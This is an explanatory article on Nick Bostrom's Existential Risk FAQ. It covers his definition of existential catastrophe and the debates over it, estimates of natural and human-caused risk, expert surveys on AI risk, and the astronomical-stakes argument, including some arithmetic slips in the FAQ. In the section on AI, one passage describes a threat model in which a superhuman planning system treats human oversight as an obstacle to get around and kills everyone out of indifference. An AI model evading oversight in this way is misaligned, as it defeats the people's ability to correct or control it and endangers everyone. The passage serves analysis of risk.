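# Nick Bostrom's Existential Risk FAQ

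## What the FAQ is and what it means by existential risk

The Existential Risk FAQ is a web document in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly answers eleven common questions about dangers that threaten humanity's whole future. Bostrom then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that has since closed. The FAQ appeared on the home page of the institute's *Existential Risk* website, next to academic papers and a long reading list. Bostrom evidently wrote it for newcomers, since he ends by suggesting that readers link to the site, translate its main papers or give money.

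Version 1.0 of the FAQ appeared at existentialrisk.com in 2011. Readers of the forum LessWrong complained in a thread, *existential-risk.org by Nick Bostrom* (2011), that a .com address looked slightly cranky, and Bostrom then moved the site to existential-risk.org that December. Version 1.2 followed in 2013 and survives as a PDF, Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013). The text now at existential-risk.com, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, is nearly the same, except that two questions differ by a few words and the web page gives the final title of a companion paper that the PDF cites under an early draft title.

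These are the FAQ's questions, shortened and slightly reworded. What is an existential risk? What are the biggest ones? How likely is humanity to succumb to one? If technology carries the risk, should we stop technological progress? Haven't doomsday predictions failed before? How can anyone study such risks? Why should I care? Shouldn't we focus on people who exist now and are in need? Isn't this a very gloomy topic? What should be done? How can I help?

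Read in order, the answers make one argument. Bostrom defines the danger, traces most of it to future technology, and reports a rough estimate of 10–20% for this century. He then addresses two likely reactions, wanting to halt technology and dismissing the argument as one more doomsday prophecy, before discussing how anyone could study an event that has never happened. He makes the moral case in the seventh answer, arguing that the future at stake is so large that protecting it should dominate other altruistic aims. He qualifies that claim in the eighth, and the remaining answers concern motivation and action. The whole argument depends on the definition, because both the probability and the stakes vary with what counts as a catastrophe.

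The FAQ's companion paper is Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in February 2013. Its earlier titles were "The Concept of Existential Risk" and then "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity". The two share whole passages almost word for word, including the estimate of total risk and much of the moral argument. The paper has notes and references, which the FAQ lacks, and the notes sometimes clarify what a term means.

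### The definition

The FAQ defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is an event that actually does either of these things, and none has ever occurred.

Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, and Bostrom does not want to call every ending a catastrophe. In the FAQ, he says extinction counts if it comes before the heat death of the universe or before humanity has fully realized its potential for creating value. Read literally, the "or" makes this too broad, because a civilization that had done everything worth doing and then died out somewhat before the heat death would have suffered a catastrophe. Bostrom is more careful in the Global Priority paper, where he adds the word "premature"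 and takes it to mean before technological maturity, his term for having capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. If humanity fulfils a reasonably large part of its potential and only then runs into hard physical limits, he counts this as an existential success.

The other half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom compares these to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage in an individual. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept, had already used both, alongside death, as examples of "terminal" risks to a single person. A permanent world dictatorship looks more like imprisonment, because prisoners keep their abilities but lose the chance to use them. A collapse from which civilization never recovers looks more like brain damage, which destroys the abilities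 themselves. The loss must be permanent to count as existential. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but still an endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom also uses "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. If humans evolved into another species, merged with intelligent machines, or replaced themselves with such machines, that would not automatically be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the new beings' quality of life were far inferior to ours. His reason is that the biological criteria for a species, such as the ability to interbreed, don't correspond to what we have reason to value. In the paper, he goes further than in the FAQ and says that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

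This breadth means the definition may miss some catastrophes. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagined a religious extremist who is the first person to have their mind copied onto a computer. The copy multiplies, thinks much faster than any human, and soon gives rise to a population of superintelligent beings with the same beliefs. They kill every human being, then colonize the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so this doesn't seem to count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction. Tying the definition to *Homo sapiens* creates the opposite problem, because it would count as a catastrophe if humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the present population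 or any future population that we care about.

Bostrom does have a reply available, which is that a future belonging to murderous fanatics is not "desirable" however content they are. In the Global Priority paper he allows that a future might hold vast numbers of very happy minds and still lack some other crucial ingredient. But then "desirable" is doing nearly all the work. (Torres's smaller worry, whether surviving chimpanzees would count as intelligent life, has a cleaner answer in one of the paper's notes. "Intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture.)

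Bostrom's original definition, from 2002, did not include the word "desirable". He described an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Desirability appeared only in his classification of the ways things could go wrong, and he already saw that it raised a problem. If a large part of what makes the future desirable is that people alive today get to enjoy it, then even a smooth transition to an excellent future eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone now living would be dead by then. Bostrom called this a profound axiological problem, meaning one about what is valuable, and declined to resolve it.

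### The four classes

The FAQ does not include the fourfold classification that accounts of existential risk often present alongside the definition. Traces of it appear, such as Bostrom's remark that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. The classification comes from the Global Priority paper and replaced a set of categories from 2002 whose names were more memorable.

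| Class (2013) | What happens | Subclasses | Nearest category in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | Crunches |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization | Shrieks, some whimpers |
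| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins or loses them | None | Some whimpers |

Bostrom built three of the 2002 categories around "posthumanity", a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. In 2013 he instead measured success by what a civilization is able to do, regardless of what kind of beings live in it. He says in a note that a mature civilization doesn't have to use all the technologies within its reach, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it chose to.

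One example of an extinction risk is an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills almost everyone it infects. Another intelligent species might then evolve in the billion or so years before the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and the new species might not have the qualities we value.

Permanent stagnation could come from a stable world regime that blocks further technological change and stays in power through ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is less plausible. Something would have to destroy global civilization every time without ever wiping out the species, regardless of what each new civilization had learned from the last. The more times civilization collapses and recovers, the more likely it is that the cycle ends in either maturity or extinction.

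The best-known example of flawed realization is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but people have built the machines in a way that does not make them conscious. Such a civilization might be immensely wealthy and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Bostrom calls a future "dismally" flawed if it realizes only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody could feasibly fix it later. An ephemeral realization starts well and then decays, for instance because humanity splinters into factions that burn up cosmic resources in a race to colonize space.

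Subsequent ruination might follow an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes it mostly for completeness, since all anyone alive now can do about it is help humanity reach maturity in good shape. Its likelihood still matters, because surviving the next few centuries is less valuable if humanity is likely to lose everything later.

In the same paper Bostrom places existential risks on a grid of scope and severity. Scope runs from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational (all or almost all future generations), and severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are those that are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Torres, writing about an earlier version of the grid, pointed out that its scope axis mixes space with time. For example, a mutation that one person passes on to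 their descendants is both personal and trans-generational.

### Whose potential, and measured how

Bostrom concedes that the definition is partly a value judgment. He says he defines extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, and flawed realization and subsequent ruination by normative ones. He does not think this makes the concept useless, since "democracy" is also partly evaluative and a jar of pebbles is still clearly not a democracy. Some cases of flawed realization should be just as easy to recognize, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused.

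The line between the two pairs is less clear than this suggests. Whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity is a factual question, but counting failure to reach it as a catastrophe is a value judgment. Bostrom makes that judgment because he thinks mature technology could plausibly produce enormous value, including astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

"Potential" is also difficult to define. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the problem in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). One natural reading is that humanity's potential is the best future still possible. Greaves tests this with a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. Because people might still overthrow the regime, the best possible future has not changed, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Yet the takeover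 is surely the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. Another reading is that potential is how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course. This fails because many of the feared scenarios are frightening because humanity would not follow that course.

What remains is expected value: the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, and the results added up. Put the free future at 100 units and the dictatorship at roughly zero. The takeover then cuts the expected value from something near 100 to about 1, even though the best case is still 100. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value, and proposes extinction as the benchmark for how large a loss has to be. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

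$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V] - E_X[V]\bigr)$$

Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future on present evidence, $E_C[V]$ is what it would be if *C* happened, and $E_X[V]$ is what it would be if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Greaves prefers to interpret "if *C* happened" in terms of what an event would cause, leaving aside what it would reveal about things already settled. Suppose a dictatorship has already made itself permanent and only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, people will expect a much worse future, but the discovery will not have caused the disaster.

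This account fits the FAQ well, since Bostrom's moral argument there relies on expected value. It also shows that the FAQ is vague about how certain a loss's permanence must be. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending is not certain to be permanent, and Torres complained that "permanent", taken strictly, excludes a civilization that lies crippled for billions of years and then recovers. But dropping the word also causes a problem. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates so many tortured people within this century that the suffering outweighs everything expected after 2200, and then the world returns to normal. A pure expected-value test would class that with extinction, but a requirement of permanence would exclude it. Greaves is open to such a requirement because she thinks the cases of real concern all lower the value of the whole future.

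The benchmark also works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. It is less clear what follows on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Greaves accepts that anyone who denies that extinction would be bad would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be.

Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge object to the ideal behind the definition, first in a preprint, *Democratising Risk* (2021), and then in a book chapter of the same name (2024). They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: transhumanism (there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living), total utilitarianism (the right thing is to maximize total well-being) and strong longtermism (in some situations we may be obliged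 to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future). Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme, that is permanent stagnation, which is on the same list as extinction through nuclear war.

The example is fair, since Bostrom does say that the other three classes are comparable in seriousness to extinction. But some of the surrounding rhetoric goes too far. For example, Cremer and Kemp write that anything short of fully exploiting available matter counts as failure, but maturity in Bostrom's sense requires having capabilities, not using all of them. Their evidence that few people share the ideal is also thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007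 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them male. Neither survey measured what the public thinks, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. Most people probably would not regard a billion peaceful years as a disaster, but this is a guess.

Bostrom's best answer appeals to moral uncertainty. He writes that our present understanding of what is valuable might well be confused, and that we may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes for humanity. If so, there is great value in keeping options open until people are wiser. He wants humanity to reach a state with far more knowledge and sounder judgment, far better global coordination, far greater technological capabilities, and values that have not been corrupted along the way. An existential catastrophe of any kind would prevent this.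 On this view, even someone who is not a transhumanist can regret the permanent loss of advanced technology, because later generations might have good reason to want it.

That answers much of the charge, but not all of it. A low-technology society whose members could change course at any time has closed off very little, so the argument from open options gives no reason to call it a catastrophe. Yet if each generation freely declined to change course, humanity would never reach technological maturity, and under the definition it would have stagnated permanently. Bostrom also argues that we have reason to avoid an outcome if we are unsure whether it would be bad but sure that it would not be good. That condition may not hold here, since many people would think a billion peaceful years very good.

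The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can keep every option open in the meantime, because getting to safety already involves choosing between values. Transhumanists see a risk in slowing technology, while others see one in speeding it up. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are worth wanting, because moral views converge most readily on avoiding extinction. A science of extinction alone would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out permanent dictatorship, which is one of Greaves's reasons for wanting a broader concept.

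## Which risks are largest, how likely they are, and where AI fits

Bostrom argues that the great majority of existential risk in the foreseeable future is anthropogenic, meaning that it arises from human activity, and that most of the biggest risks seem to come from technologies that don't exist yet. Humanity has a long record of surviving natural hazards, so the risk from them over a couple of centuries is probably small, and he says direct study of particular hazards supports this. His claim about natural hazards is much easier to test than his claim about human activity and future technologies.

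### How small is natural risk?

The FAQ contains no figure for natural risk, but Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out a ceiling for it from little more than humanity's age. They assume that the chance of dying out naturally is the same every year. If the yearly rate is μ, the probability of lasting at least *t* years is

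$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If the extinction rate were one per 870,000 years on average, the genus would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. The upper bound on the rate is higher if we count only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* or require more certainty.

| Track record | Chance of lasting that long at the ceiling rate | Ceiling per year | Ceiling per century |
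|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | about 0.01% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | about 0.1% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | about 0.7% |

Even the last row, the most cautious, leaves natural extinction far less likely than the 10–20% total that Bostrom reports for this century.

This calculation may be biased, because nobody would be around to do it if humanity had died out. Bostrom concedes in a note to the Global Priority paper that such selection effects may weaken the argument somewhat. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the problem by supposing that early humans needed some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If extinction rates had been very high, most of the few lineages that reached this step would have done so quickly and would look back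 on a shorter history than ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the ceilings on the extinction rate by at most about a factor of two, however slow the step is. The bias becomes serious only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, with practically no chance of happening early. That seems implausible, since some groups in Africa showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before everyone else.

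Direct evidence also suggests that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews each hazard in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Astronomers have traced about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century is around 1 in 120,000. The vast lava flows that accompanied several mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself.

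Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, doesn't dispute that the survival record implies a low extinction rate, but thinks the record has little relevance to our situation. The hazards may not have changed much, but the population facing them is radically different. Modern civilization depends on global economic and infrastructure systems that a large eruption or solar storm could disrupt. Civilization of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, and the earlier survival of Stone Age hunters is poor evidence about whether modern civilization would withstand such a disruption.

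This is a gap in the FAQ's argument, because Bostrom's definition covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and humanity's survival record limits only the estimated risk of extinction. How much the gap matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom thinks they probably would, and Baum is less sure. But the objection gives little support to the idea that nature is the main danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that a natural disease could carry even a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold. Most of the danger would then come from the modern conditions. Similarly, if a government mistook a small asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliated, it would be hard to call the result a natural disaster. Baum accepts this too, and says a case could be made for dropping the distinction between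 natural and human-caused risks altogether.

A low natural risk doesn't show that anthropogenic risk is high, and the historical record of anthropogenic risk is too short to help estimate it. Baum applies a standard formula for events that have never happened, one divided by three times the number of years without a failure. It gives about 0.4% a year for the 77 years since the first nuclear weapon, but this mostly reflects how recent nuclear weapons are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rougher comparison, using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on annual natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, as is much else in this area.

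### Bostrom's list

Bostrom names three leading dangers: advanced forms of synthetic biology, nanotechnology weaponry (weapons built through control of matter at the molecular scale), and machine superintelligence. He says there "appear to be" significant existential risks in these. He is more tentative about a second, longer list, where there "might also be" such risks:

- future evolution towards some dystopia
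- the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living
- races to colonize space
- nuclear arms races
- climate change and other environmental disturbances
- unwise use of human enhancement
- technologies and practices that make permanent global totalitarianism more likely

He adds that some of the biggest risks may be ones nobody has discovered.

Bostrom's ranking varies somewhat. In the Global Priority paper, he puts totalitarianism and simulation risks alongside the three main technologies and considers them all far more important than the minor risks that are easy to study within established disciplines.

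Nuclear war and climate change are on the second list because a disaster can be appalling without being existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, but still thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, while Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have barely explored the worst cases.

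Of the three main examples, synthetic biology looks at least as worrying as it did in 2013. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, because such bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Nanotechnology weapons now get less attention, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's review mentions the underlying technology in only one sentence, as theorized but undeveloped. AI is now the most discussed of the three.

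### Where the 10–20% comes from

Bostrom says nobody can rigorously quantify total existential risk, but that estimates of 10–20% for this century are "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". The first note of the Global Priority paper gives two sources for this.

One is the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. To decide how much weight to give future people's welfare, its economists allowed for a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would go extinct. Over a century that compounds to

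$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or 9.5%, which is presumably the lower end of Bostrom's range. But 0.1% was an input to a discount rate, and it lends little support to anyone who wants to know how likely extinction actually is.

The other is an informal poll with a median of 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* conference in Oxford that July for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These were the medians:

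| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
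| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The table shows why the FAQ lists the risks it does. Respondents thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests respondents thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone.

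The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people answered. They left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They tell readers to treat the results with caution, and Bostrom says in his note that the respondents may not represent experts more widely. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe usually already think the subject is serious.

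Both figures also cover only extinction, although Bostrom presents them as typical of estimates of total existential risk, which is broader. If the risk of extinction alone were 10–20%, the total would have to be higher.

### Later estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives the best-known later estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. The largest part is the risk from AI whose goals conflict with ours, which he puts at one in ten. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. Ord meant these numbers to convey the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to treat them as partly guesswork. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, so the closeness of his total to 19% isn't independent confirmation.

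The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much more careful. As Hadshar describes it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, worked through four stages of deliberation between June and October. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The figures were 20% and 9% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and 3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI.

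Both groups were therefore well below the 2008 median for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, changed neither group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them about existential catastrophe, which is closer to Bostrom's concept than extinction is. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

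AI researchers as a whole fall somewhere in between. A 2023 survey asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. At the Harvard event, the mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. The audience had chosen to attend, and this kind of selection can skew a poll's results, including those of the Oxford poll.

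The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions in the 2023 survey took an existential-risk perspective for granted. When Karanam and colleagues at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worries them most about AI, only 3% gave priority to existential risk. They ran their survey in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew noted in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). But the 3% figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may sensibly name misinformation as their top worry because it is already here.

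In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried seek them out.

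The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is slow, the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%, and 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. (Language models have been polled as well, for what it's worth. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 of them answered the 2023 survey's question, but they learned from human writing and are hardly independent witnesses.)

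An estimate of 10–20% looks high for extinction, because experts in 2026 gave about that probability to a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive, even when they assumed rapid AI progress. The figure is easier to defend as an estimate of existential risk in Bostrom's broad sense, which also includes futures in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control. Few surveys have covered that whole category, and the concerned and sceptical groups who did discuss an AI-caused version of it disagreed sharply.

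### AI in the FAQ

The FAQ has no question devoted to AI, but the text on the Future of Humanity Institute's site mentions it in four places. Bostrom highlights machine superintelligence as one of three major risks. His definition of existential risk includes intelligent machines as possible successors to humanity. Minds running on computers account for the largest of his estimates of how many lives the future could hold, so they are also a large part of what humanity could lose. Near the end, he recommends the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from superintelligence.

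Bostrom doesn't explain in the FAQ how AI would cause a catastrophe, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives three routes. First, people might use AI to wage more destructive wars, or it might help a military crisis escalate. Second, AI might advance other dangerous sciences, such as biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Third, and most directly linked to extinction, people might lose control of a system that plans better than any human and whose goals don't fully match ours. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around, then alter the Earth's environment on a vast scale for its own purposes and kill everyone out of indifference.

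Bostrom wrote that superintelligence might arrive "later this century". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts on high-level machine intelligence, a less demanding threshold than superintelligence. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has comparable forecasts from April and May 2026. They concern a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters,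 and experts gave a one in four chance that it would come after 2065. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it happens gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so these forecasts are compatible with doubting that it will come by then.

These forecasts may be too slow. The same experts expected the best AI systems to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Either way, "later this century" still describes what most forecasters expect, though the phrase now seems to suggest too long a wait.

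### Failed prophecies and missing methods

Bostrom takes the history of failed doomsday predictions seriously. He says doomsayers cause some needless fear, but do most of their harm by using up people's willingness to respond and making careful work look silly by association. He also thinks separating science from superstition is not enough, because scientists can be overconfident too. His examples are the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine from overpopulation, and the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report warned that growth would run into the planet's limits. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that researchers increasingly expect world population to peak and start falling this century.

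Past false alarms don't show that future technology is safe. In the Global Priority paper, Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether the lion is there.

The methods Bostrom describes provide stronger evidence for some risks than for others. For asteroids, researchers can count craters, watch the sky and model the damage. For climate change, they can run simulations. For future technologies, they can only work out what physics would permit, which safeguards are feasible and how people might use the results. Some arguments, such as the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument, are meant to cover all the risks at once. Its conclusion, based on our place in the order of all humans who will ever live, is that there may not be very many more. Bostrom also suggests studying the cognitive biases that distort intuitions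 about catastrophe. None of these methods produces a figure like 10–20%, so he relies on what people who have thought about the question tend to say.

Bostrom's warning about overconfidence applies to some extent to the estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. He says the estimate relies heavily on subjective judgment and that the real risk might be substantially higher or lower. But calling it "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue" makes an informal poll and a discounting assumption sound like a body of opinion. The estimate is also very hard to refute, because someone who accepted it would still expect humanity to reach 2100 unharmed.

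The Global Priority paper contains a better argument, about confident reassurance. If an analysis concludes that some disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger than the probability it gives, and then most of the risk comes from the possible mistake. If the sceptics who put an AI catastrophe at 0.12% allowed a 10% chance that the concerned group was right to say 20%, their own estimate would rise to about 2%, roughly seventeen times higher. If the concerned group gave the sceptics even odds of being right, their 20% would fall only to about 10%. Doubt changes a very small probability by a much larger factor than a moderate one, but it doesn't show whether 15% ought to be 5% or 30%.

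## Why reducing existential risk might come first

Bostrom's moral argument depends less on the exact probability of catastrophe than on how much a catastrophe would destroy. He takes the central idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people would say the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

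In the Global Priority paper, Bostrom adds that the world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population, so imagining something a bit worse than these gives no sense of the scale of an existential catastrophe. On this view, extinction is so bad mainly because of the future it would prevent.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom starts with people living only on Earth. If the planet can sustain a billion people for a billion years, that makes

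$$10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}\ \text{life-years} = 10^{16}\ \text{lives of 100 years}$$

He then considers people living throughout the reachable universe, and finally minds that run on computers.

| Who lives | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | $10^{18}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | $10^{34}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| Software minds across the reachable universe | $10^{54}$ | $10^{52}$ |

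The paper's notes list the assumptions behind the larger figures. For biological humans, Bostrom assumes that our descendants could reach matter up to about 15 billion light years away, and that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Each planet adds $10^{18}$ life-years, so his total implies roughly $10^{16}$ planets and $10^{19}$ stars.

For software minds, he uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that one star could power $10^{42}$ computing operations per second, and assumes that a human brain performs $10^{17}$. One star could then run $10^{25}$ minds at once. If stars last five billion years on average, $10^{19}$ of them give about $5 \times 10^{53}$ years of experience, close to Bostrom's figure. (He also puts the total at $10^{71}$ operations, but $10^{54}$ years at that speed would take more than $10^{78}$. The discrepancy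 is about the number of seconds in a year, so this is probably a slip in units.)

Bostrom admits that several of these inputs are debatable, but says changing them by a few orders of magnitude would hardly matter. A more serious doubt is whether software could have experiences, since the last factor of $10^{20}$ depends on it.

He then multiplies these totals by very small reductions in risk. One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$, so with $10^{16}$ lives at stake, cutting existential risk by that much is worth $10^8$ lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom's paper correctly gives the value as "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". The FAQ on the Future of Humanity Institute's site gives it as ten times a billion, which is a hundred times too high. Multiplying by one millionth, instead of one millionth of a percentage point, produces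 that figure.

Both texts also contain a mistake in the opposite direction. Bostrom supposes there is only a 1% chance that the figure of $10^{52}$ lives is right, and considers a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-20}$:

$$10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}\ \text{lives}$$

He gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is $10^{20}$ and therefore ten billion times too few.

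Neither slip changes the form of the argument, in which Bostrom multiplies an enormous number by a small probability and still gets an enormous result. But the FAQ's slip does affect a later comparison, where Bostrom says one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. With the Earth-only figure and correct arithmetic, a reduction of $10^{-8}$ is worth only a tenth as much, so the comparison holds only with a larger reduction or one of the bigger estimates.

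### From speed to safety

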